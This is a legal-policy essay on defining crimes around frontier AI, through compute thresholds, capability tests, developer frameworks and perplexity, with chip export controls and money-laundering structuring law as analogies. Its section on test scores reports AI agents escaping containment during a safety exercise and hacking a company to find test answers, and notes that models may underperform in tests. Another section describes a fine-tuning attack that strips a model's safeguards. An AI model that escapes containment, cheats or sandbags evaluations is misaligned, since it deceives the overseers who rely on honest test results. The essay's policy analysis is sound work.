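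US law already has a compute threshold that can lead to prison, although it applies to investors. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe the Treasury Department's January 2025 rule, which prohibits certain investments in Chinese companies if they involve AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences. The emergency-powers statute behind the rule punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison. Above 10^23 operations, an investor may have to notify the Treasury, and at $3.38 an hour a run of that size costs less than $250,000. Such wide coverage may suit a rule meant to keep American money out of a whole sector, but it is much harder to defend in a law whose stated purpose is to stop catastrophically dangerous models.

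Criminal law often uses crude numbers, as supporters of a flat ban can point out. A driver just over the blood alcohol limit commits an offence even if he drives well, though a first offence rarely means years in prison. Alcohol affects drivers much as it did thirty years ago, so that limit still tracks danger about as well as when the legislature chose it, whereas a compute limit stops doing so within a few years as algorithms improve.

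The argument that a compute threshold is only a first filter is weakest for dangerous models that fall below the threshold. A second stage can exempt harmless models that crossed it, but never examines the models below it. If a developer in 2029 can match today's 10^26 models with 4.4 × 10^24 operations, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act's present figure generally will not be able to cover the resulting model.

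## Offences defined by what a model can do

A law can avoid the problem of falling compute requirements by naming the dangerous capability itself. A statute covering any model that can attack a power grid without human help would apply whether training took 10^26 operations or 4.4 × 10^24, and whether the developer used one run, four runs or another model's outputs. Better algorithms will let more developers build such models, and the statute would cover those models too.

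Offences defined by capability give developers less certainty than offences defined by compute. A developer can forecast compute before a run begins, but it learns what a model can do only by testing it. Suppose a model fails a monthly test for a forbidden capability on 1 March and passes on 1 April. It gained the capability during March, when nobody knew. A knowledge requirement would protect the developer for March, but from 1 April it would knowingly hold a forbidden model. Under a ban on possession, like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the developer would need a grace period to report the model and secure or delete it.

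Legislators can define the capability in words or by a score on a named test. They can also rely on a threshold the developer has declared in its safety framework, a published document in which a company says which capabilities require which safeguards.

### Descriptions in two Senate bills

The sponsors of the Ban Act have described superintelligence in several ways. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range" of fields, and any that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. According to Stan, the bill they introduced three weeks later covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier wording is still worth testing because other drafters use similar phrases.

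U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) on 21 July 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The definition also covers systems that combine several models. Providers would have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. The penalty would be a daily fine, with no prison term.

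A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would determine which capabilities meet this description and periodically reassess its methods. However, the definition does not refer to the Board's findings, so a court could disagree with them. The duty to give access would apply immediately, although the Board would have up to 120 days to hold its first meeting. Providers could contest the need to register a model, but the fine is for failing to give the agency access, and the bill does not connect the two. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the bill has no process for resolving disagreements over test results.

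The bill partly offsets this with a right to cure. Before starting an enforcement action, the Attorney General must notify the provider and give it seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. A provider that misread the definition would get a warning before it faced a penalty. A criminal statute with a vague trigger would need a similar provision.

### The rule of fair notice

Under the US Constitution, a court will strike down a criminal law as too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police, prosecutors and juries to set the standard themselves. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished state contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the locality, because employers in one place paid various rates and nobody could say where a locality ended. In *Kolender v.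 Lawson* (1983), it struck down a California law that required people stopped on the street to show "credible and reliable" identification, because each police officer could decide what was credible.

Laws may still use words of degree, and *Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows roughly where the limit lies. A federal statute increased sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was serious enough. The Supreme Court held that these uncertainties together made the clause void. It did not generally object to asking a jury whether the accused's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

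The Ban Act's definition of a precursor, any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, has much the same defect as the clause in *Johnson*. A jury would have to imagine how a present trait could lead to a system nobody has built, then decide how likely that route must be to count. The six listed traits are less open to this objection because a jury can examine the model itself.

Even so, the first trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, is a matter of degree. Reason cites a November estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly". Reason considers "automate" easier to apply because it has no adverb, but a court would still have to decide how much of the research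 process a system must automate, since software has chosen training settings automatically for more than a decade.

Vagueness and breadth are separate objections. The sponsors have said that current models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. If a model can plainly do this, its developer has fair notice and can't object that the law is vague, only that Congress has banned too much.

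### "Match or exceed human cognitive performance"

The introduced bill does not specify which humans a model is to be compared with. Suppose a tester sets 200 tasks, and a model beats the median adult on 130 of them (65%) and a professional in the relevant field on 90 (45%). Under the bill's "most domains or tasks", the model is superintelligence if compared with the median adult but lawful if compared with the professional. If the tester adds 100 tasks that the model fails, its share against the median adult drops to 43%, and it is lawful on either comparison.

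The summary's wording is even looser, because "a broad range" of tasks might be fewer than half and "match" includes a model that performs only equally well. Congress also has no settled definition of superintelligence. According to Congress Docket, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition also mentions long-term autonomous operation, which does not appear in press accounts of the Sanders and Casar definition.

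The government's case would be strongest for a system that outperformed every expert at nearly everything, because nobody would have to guess whether it qualified. For a model that matches average adults at some tasks and specialists at others, the summary's phrase looks much like the "current rate" of wages in *Connally*, and a court would probably find it too vague to support a prison sentence. Congress could remove most of the vagueness by naming the comparison group, the kinds of task and the required share.

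### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

Without a clause about modification, developers could escape a capability trigger through superficial changes, such as training a model to decline to use a dangerous capability that it still has. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues stripped the safeguards from an OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

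American gun law has used similar words for decades. Federal law treats a gun as a machinegun if someone can "readily" restore it to automatic fire, and an appeals court held in 1973 that a gun met this test even though restoring it would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a facial challenge to a rule that applied the words "may readily be converted" to kits of gun parts. One person who had never seen such a kit had turned it into a working gun in 21 minutes. The rule also listed relevant factors, including time, expertise, equipment and expense. "Easily" could therefore be workable, particularly if a regulation spells out how to judge it. Warner's "could be modified" omits "easily", and someone with enough compute could modify almost any model into a dangerous one.

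Models differ from guns in that nobody knows in advance all the ways to improve them. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's score in mathematics by fine-tuning it on 1,000 questions, which would cost roughly $23 in rented chips. The modification was easy once they had found the method, but someone who had published the original weights a few months earlier could not have known that it would work. A fair statute would judge how easy a modification is by the methods that were publicly known, or known to the developer, at the time of release.

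### How much a knowledge requirement helps

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a shop selling drug accessories, the Supreme Court said that a knowledge requirement may reduce a law's vagueness. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Court had struck down a Pennsylvania provision that exposed doctors to prosecution if they misjudged whether a foetus might be viable, a point on which experts differed. It did so partly because the provision had no such requirement, so a doctor could break it in good faith.

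Knowledge requirements work well when the facts are uncertain. A developer that honestly does not know its model can design a pathogen would not be guilty of knowingly releasing one that can. But when the standard itself is unclear, there is nothing definite for the accused to know. Executives' emails calling a model "superhuman" would show what they thought of it, but not that they and Congress meant the same thing by the word.

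A demanding wilfulness requirement can sometimes save a vague criminal statute. In *Screws v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court upheld a civil rights statute by requiring intent to take away a right that a law or court decision had already made definite. Three dissenting justices objected that a bad purpose cannot make an undefined crime definite. The Court's approach would do little to cure the Ban Act's vagueness, because no earlier decisions define superintelligence. Recklessness, which *Reason* reports is enough under the Act, may make the problem worse. A developer that cannot tell whether its model "matches" human performance is already aware of a risk that it does, so vaguer wording leaves developers more exposed.

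Defenders of the Act could cite *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), about a lorry carrying explosive liquid through a tunnel. The Court thought it fair that someone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct should bear the risk of crossing the line. Frontier developers are rich, well advised and in some cases openly trying to build superintelligence. The Court's reasoning has some force against a company that says it aims to build the forbidden system, but much less against one working on an ordinary coding assistant.

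A knowledge requirement also does little to stop officials from choosing whom to pursue. In August 2026, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration had "opaque standards" for judging a model's national security risk and had responded haphazardly to models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Similar opacity in a criminal statute would raise the problem of arbitrary enforcement in *Kolender*.

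### Scores on a named test

A test score depends on both the model and its setup, even though it looks as precise as a compute figure. The setup is the software and rules around the model, which determine what information the model receives, what it can store and how many attempts it gets.

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to figures from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a statute made it a crime to release a model that scores 80% or more but did not specify the setup, Astra would be over the threshold on one setup and under it on the other, and a court would probably give the accused the benefit of the doubt.

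Specifying the standard setup would settle the case but could produce odd results. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in that setup. A 75% threshold would therefore forbid Fable but allow OpenAI's Astra, even though Astra had solved the entire test under other conditions. Developers could also build models that score poorly in the statutory setup but well in their own.

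Alternatively, a statute could count the best score that anyone can get from the model. This would cover capabilities that the developer's own tests miss, but the developer could not be certain that a legal model would stay legal, because a stranger may find a better setup a year after release. The developer would then be supplying a forbidden model without having changed it. The statute could avoid this by counting only setups that the developer has used or knows about, and by requiring the developer to act within a set time after learning of a better one.

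Chance also affects whether a model reaches a threshold. On a test of 100 independent tasks, a model with a true success rate of 79% would score 80 or more almost half the time. If an investigator ran the test three times, the chance of at least one such score would be more than 80%. So the statute has to fix the number of runs and whether the average or the best result counts. For a criminal charge, it would be sensible to require the average to exceed the threshold by more than the test's margin of error.

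High scores can also mislead, because a model may have seen the questions in training or may cheat. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers. A score obtained that way shows a worrying skill, but not necessarily the one under test. Models may also underperform in tests, so a low score does not prove that a model is safe. Testers can keep the questions secret to prevent memorisation, but developers then have less warning of what will count against them. Publishing the skills, the pass mark and sample questions, as examination boards do, would give developers fair notice without revealing the test.

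Named tests also go out of date. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored below 1%. Eight months later a model had a perfect score, so the test could no longer distinguish that model from a stronger one under the same setup.

### Thresholds that developers declare

California's SB 53 leaves large developers to write their own frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their risk practices while government bodies check their claims. The federal FRONTIER Act follows the same pattern with tighter limits. Large developers would have to publish catastrophic-risk thresholds, comply with them, meet federal minimum requirements and undergo an annual independent audit (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*,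 2026).

If breaking one's own framework were a crime, the accused would have little ground to claim poor notice, because they wrote the rule, but the law would differ from company to company. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that completes 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and another sets its limit at 60%. If both released models that complete 40%, only the more cautious company's executives would go to prison. Minimum requirements would narrow the gap if they were definite. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which two honest experts could easily judge differently.

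Criminal liability would also give developers a reason to set the line high, or to lower their obligations as they approached it. Companies have already revised their frameworks at awkward moments:

- In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first applied a stricter tier of protections to a model, it narrowed that tier's security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders.
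- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that November that the organisers of a critical public statement had cited the decision.

These revisions show that developers can loosen a threshold they set themselves once it starts to constrain them. They were not attempts to avoid prosecution, since no such crime existed, and a company may revise a framework because it has learnt something. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can see that a framework has been weakened, but the developer can still weaken it. A criminal statute could delay when any weaker threshold takes effect and keep it from applying to models already in training.

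Late declaration and missing tests are harder to prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its main evaluations from three months to six, and disclosed that it had finished one earlier set three days late. The delay was harmless, but under a law triggered by declaration, a developer's conduct would be lawful until it made the declaration. A developer that ran no tests could say it knew of nothing to declare. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not apply to a developer that had no particular reason to suspect the capability, so the statute needs a separate duty to test by a fixed date.

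Current practice is better than these incentives suggest. Anthropic adopted the stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its model had reached the threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risk that July. In September 2026 OpenAI applied its "critical" designation for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of its framework required the company to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

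If continuing development after such a designation had been a crime, OpenAI's announcement would have been the prosecution's best evidence. The company's lawyers would have had every reason to ask for more tests before announcing anything. Legislators who want candid warnings should therefore make a precautionary declaration inadmissible as proof that the model has crossed the threshold, and punish concealment instead.

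### Perplexity as a yardstick

Developers could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on one measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed perplexity, which is the exponential of the pretraining loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that under the proposal each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

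Perplexity has an advantage over compute because a better training method that lowers the loss moves a model towards the limit even if the operation count stays the same. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, though not clearly the right measure for pacing. A developer can also measure perplexity before the later stages of training, earlier than most capability tests.

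Kaplan replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool but a weak basis for a limit. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such a limit would also be easy to game, because the measured loss depends on which text is used and what training comes before the measurement, and a developer could stay within the limit just by making its model predict worse.

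Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a cap would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on an index of many capability tests rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier of these models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the frontier gained 10 points a year, models held at the cap would still gain about five. Ivanov doubts whether the result carries over to the leading closed models, especially once a cap has pushed all their developers' effort into later training. That shift would probably make the cap less effective.

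Improvements after pretraining would make a perplexity limit go out of date too. The limit may still suit a voluntary agreement among a few companies that share data and can correct the measure. It would be a poor element of a crime, at least until an independent body chose the test text and decided when to measure the model.

### Combined triggers

Compute and capability thresholds work better in sequence. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must test it, and the result determines any further duty. This avoids a circularity in Warner's bill, where a provider has to know what its model can do before it knows whether it must submit the model for testing.

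The Hawley–Blumenthal bill starts with a compute threshold, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes as deliberately high. But under the text on congress.wiki, the bill bans deployment if the developer hasn't met its duties, regardless of how the model performs. The lapsed S. 5616 went further and would have let an official prohibit release on the basis of an evaluation.

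The compute threshold still goes out of date, but it can be much lower when the only immediate consequence of crossing it is a test. Suppose the duty to test begins at 10^25 operations, and a dangerous capability now takes 10^26. If the compute required halves every 8 months, it would fall below the threshold in about 27 months. If it halves every 16 months, that would take about 53 months. A legislature could also require a test whenever a developer has reason to believe that a model below the threshold has the capability.

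Criminal penalties can then attach to acts that are easier to define, such as wilfully skipping or falsifying the test, or knowingly releasing a model after receiving formal notice that it had failed. To establish the second offence, the prosecution would prove that the developer received the notice and knowingly released the model anyway, so a jury would not have to decide what counts as human performance. Before the notice became final, the developer would need a prompt way to challenge the result, including the test setup that produced it.

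Such an offence depends heavily on the tester. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a proposal for mandatory evaluation by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's staff and tools. A rule that barred release until testing was complete would turn a backlog into a ban and could make people criminals because an agency was slow. Allowing a single short extension, after which the developer could release the model unless an official had found a specific danger, would limit both problems.

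## Chip export controls: a criminal limit that products were designed to stay under

US controls on exporting AI chips are the closest existing example of a numerical computing limit backed by criminal penalties. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send chips above certain performance limits to China, and anyone who wilfully ships them without one faces up to 20 years in prison. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has repeatedly designed products that fall just below the limits. The government changed the limits and did not prosecute the company.

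### From a technical figure to a crime

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to control exports but contains no chip figures. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the technical limits by regulation. Entry 3A090 on its control list describes the restricted chips, and other provisions set out which destinations require a licence. Shipping a listed chip to China without a licence breaks the regulations, and the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section makes any breach of them unlawful.

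BIS can punish a breach with a civil penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, without proving that the breach was wilful. Wilfully committing, attempting or conspiring to commit a breach is a crime, with a maximum fine of $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

Courts have generally read "wilfully" in export and sanctions cases as the Supreme Court did in *Bryan*. In *United States v. Mousavi* (2010), a sanctions case, a federal appeals court required proof that the accused knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew of the particular licensing rule. A chip smuggler who knows the shipment is illegal can therefore be convicted even if he had never heard of the performance limit.

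### The 2022 limits and Nvidia's first redesigns

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its score is the same.

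The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip that missed either one was not covered. Within about a month Nvidia had announced the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it slowed the links on its newer H100 to make the H800. Both chips kept their full processing performance for AI work. Slower links make it harder to train a model on thousands of chips together, but engineers can partly work around that. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula.

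BIS closed the gap on 17 October 2023, 375 days after the first rule, by dropping link speed as a condition. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that parameter. By that date, the A800 had been on sale for about eleven months and the H800 for about seven.

The revision also defined the chip score's calculation more precisely and renamed the score total processing performance (TPP). Companies had complained that the score in the 2022 rule could be calculated in several ways, and BIS agreed in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that its criteria had not been adequate for a consistent interpretation. For a year, then, it had been somewhat unclear how to calculate a limit that people could be imprisoned for violating.

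### Performance density and the H20

BIS could not rely on TPP alone, because a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones. According to Export Compliance Daily, the agency wanted to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". It therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest tier of the 2023 rule covers a data-centre chip with either

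- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on 814 square millimetres, a density of 19.4. If Nvidia split the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, but would still need a licence because its density would still be 19.4. The density rule therefore works against splitting, but it doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600. Ten equal chips of about 1,580 each would not need a licence, though a customer would have to buy and connect ten times as many.

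A second tier covers data-centre chips somewhat below these limits. A chip falls into this tier if it has a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter could send such chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, if the government did not object.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, avoided both tiers. Its TPP is 2,368, which is 1.3% below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9. If the H20 had been 2% faster, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS of its sales.

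| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | How it stood under the rule of its time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Below the 2022 link-speed limit |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Below the 2022 link-speed limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Below the 2023 limits of 2,400 TPP and 3.2 density |

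The 2023 limits did reduce the processing performance of the chips Nvidia could sell to China. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's processing performance, whereas the H800 had lost none. But because the rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia restored it to 900 gigabytes per second, and it gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100. The H20 was poor for training but good for running trained models, because memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can generate text. Running models became more important as developers turned to reasoning models, a change that BIS's two measures did not account for.

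BIS exempted chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800, so that its limits would not cover more and more consumer hardware as technology improved. Nvidia's top gaming card had a TPP of about 5,300, and within months the company released a version for China at about 4,700.

### From the H20 ban to the H200 licence

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". The government took about 16 months from that warning to control the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, needed a licence for China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on stock and orders it had made while the product was lawful. *The October 2023 Reload*, an online history by The Fab, describes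 a pattern of the government responding to workarounds every six to twelve months. The response to the A800 and H800 roughly fits that pattern, coming about 12 months after the 2022 rule, but the response to the H20 came 18 months after the 2023 rule.

The government then reversed direction. It began to license the H20 in August 2025, and a rule effective on 15 January 2026 ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for stronger chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the Nvidia H200 as an example. Officials now consider applications for these chips case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that the US has sufficient supply and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times that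 of the H20, which had been off limits nine months earlier. Changes in trade policy explain the reversal better than changes in the chips' capabilities.

### Lawful redesign and criminal evasion

BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* also prohibits any transaction, or "any other action", whose purpose is to evade the export rules. A wilful breach carries the same 20-year maximum. The prohibition does not require a completed export, so it could cover someone who has only set up a shell company to buy chips for a hidden customer. Prosecutors must prove intent to evade and, for a criminal conviction, wilfulness.

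A literal reading of "any other action" might include designing a chip to fall below the limit, and Nvidia certainly chose the A800's link speed because of the rule. But the licence requirement applied only to chips above the published limits, and Nvidia complied by selling a chip that really was below them. Nvidia also said that customers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. If buyers could have restored the full speed with a software update, prosecutors would have had a much stronger argument that the reduction was a disguise. Wilfulness would also have been hard to prove against a company that publicly announced what it was doing and received no objection under the existing rule.

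A false declaration is different because it hides facts that determine whether the exporter needs a licence. The regulations forbid making false or misleading statements to officials or concealing material facts from them, directly or through another person. They also treat each statement as continuing to apply. Suppose a Malaysian company tells BIS that it will keep 1,000 chips in its own data centre, then agrees six months later to send them to China. It must report the change even if its first statement was true. Moving the chips without a licence would be a further violation.

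Recent prosecutions concern this kind of concealment. In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destination. The owner faced up to ten years in prison. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The Justice Department announced the cases on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The new policy gave the smugglers no defence, because they had no licence and had lied about the shipments.

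A federal indictment in Florida, announced in November 2025, accused four people of conspiring to send A100s and other chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. It alleged that they used a sham property company and got about 400 A100s to China. The A100 exceeds the 4,800 limit by only 4%, but prosecutors can prove this with just the model number and the published specifications. They would need the developer's logs to prove that a training run exceeded a compute limit by 4%.

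### The control on model weights

In January 2025, BIS extended export controls from chips to the models trained on them. Its AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting such weights without a required licence would have carried the same penalties as smuggling chips.

The control had three main exceptions. It did not cover models whose weights the developer had published. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best published one, so its reach would have shrunk automatically as open models improved. Finally, a licence exception let companies based in the United States and 18 allied or partner countries send weights to most destinations. The second exception would have been the hardest to apply in court. A prosecutor would have had to prove both the operation count and that no published model was more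 powerful at the time of export, and different tests can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but most companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed it.

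During that time an exporter of model weights had to rely on an announcement that contradicted the written law. A prosecutor would have struggled to show that an exporter who relied on it acted wilfully. Chip exporters were less safe, because some older restrictions overlapped with the new ones. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance reminding exporters that they still needed licences for companies headquartered in China, since that requirement predated the abandoned rule.

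### Renting chips instead of buying them

A larger gap in the chip limits was that a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in another country and use them over the internet, with no need for a redesigned chip. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A company commenting on the 2022 rule warned about the gap. BIS replied in October 2023 that it was also concerned and was still considering what to do.

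It acted on 19 November 2026, more than three years later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The limit is therefore low enough to affect many operators that are not supporting frontier training.

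The new rule measures capacity rather than work done, so it applies as soon as the data centre provides enough chips, whatever the customer trains. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Splitting a contract between two linked sites would therefore not reduce the capacity that counts towards the limit.

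The limit is harder to apply to unlinked sites. Suppose a customer rents 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected data centres with different owners. Each is below the limit, but together they could perform 10^26 operations in about 14 months if the customer could coordinate them. Running one training job across all ten might make them count as linked, though their owners might not know. The customer could also be guilty of evasion if it divided the contract to avoid the licence requirement, but a court would have to decide whether that was more like making a false declaration or designing the A800.

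A data centre that was already providing this much computing power must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt. Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were lawful. A criminal case over an earlier rental would be much harder to win if the operator had relied on BIS's published advice.

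### What carries over to training runs

BIS has been able to keep adjusting its limits because Congress did not put them in the statute. The revisions made the controls more effective than the 2022 limits alone would have been, since the H800 would otherwise have remained on sale at full processing performance. But each revision came after companies had sold the chips it was meant to stop, and those chips stayed in China.

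Speed also meant less notice for companies. BIS declined to give six months' warning of the 2022 rule because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile equipment. The 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS made the text public. Short notice is easier to defend for an exporter, who can hold back a shipment, than for a developer three months into a training run. The Constitution also limits how an agency may change what counts as a criminal offence.

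A regulator would find it harder to keep up with changes in training runs than with redesigned chips. Nvidia had to announce its redesigned chips to sell them, so anyone could compare their specifications with the rule. Exporting them also produces invoices, customs forms and chances to inspect the goods. A developer can change its training method without telling anyone, then train a model and use it in its own data centre without releasing it or creating any such record.

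Staying below a chip limit can also have different consequences from staying below a training compute limit. The H20 had lower processing performance, which customers could make up for by buying more chips but not by using each chip more cleverly. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however, may be as capable as one trained with 10^26 if its developer has slightly better methods. The A800 is more comparable to that model because it met the legal limit while keeping most of what the government wanted to restrict.

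## Structuring offences in money-laundering law

Nvidia broke no law by designing the A800 to fall just below an export limit. But a bank customer who keeps cash deposits just below a reporting limit to avoid the report commits a federal crime called structuring, even if the money comes from a legal source. Congress created the offence in 1986 because some courts had refused to punish people for staying below the reporting limit when no law prohibited it. Tax investigators later used it to seize money from shopkeepers and farmers whom nobody had linked to any other crime.

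### The $10,000 report

Drug dealers and others who take payment in cash usually have to get it into a bank before they can invest it or send it abroad. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the Treasury require reports of cash transactions, so that investigators can trace such money. The Act sets no dollar threshold for these reports. The Treasury set one of $10,000 in a 1972 regulation and has not adjusted it for inflation since, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024).

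Banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses must file a currency transaction report when a person's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day. The report goes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and gives the name, address and identification number of the person who made the transactions and of anyone they were acting for. Most reports describe lawful business, and investigators mainly search them for names that have come up in their cases.

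A customer who wants to stay out of the database can split an $18,000 deposit, putting in $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Neither deposit exceeds the limit, so the bank does not have to file a cash report.

### Why early prosecutions failed

Before 1986 no statute mentioned splitting transactions, so prosecutors relied on general laws against concealing material facts from the government and against wilfully causing a crime through someone else. They argued that customers who split a transaction had hidden it from the Treasury and caused the bank to fail to file a report.

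In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, rejected this argument. On 13 November 1980 Anzalone had bought three cheques totalling more than $25,000 from one bank. Over the next few weeks he bought nine more, totalling $75,000. No cheque exceeded $10,000, and all of them went to a brokerage to pay for bonds for the wife and mother of a public official.

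The court noted that Congress had allowed the Treasury to demand reports from anyone involved in a cash transaction, but the Treasury had demanded them only from financial institutions. A customer who read the regulation would probably conclude that he had no duty. Neither the Act nor the regulations prohibited splitting transactions, as the head of GAO had told Congress in 1981. The Treasury had known of flaws in its rules since 1975. The court held that punishing Anzalone would violate his constitutional right to fair warning, and that the government should use plain language if it wanted to impose a duty on customers.

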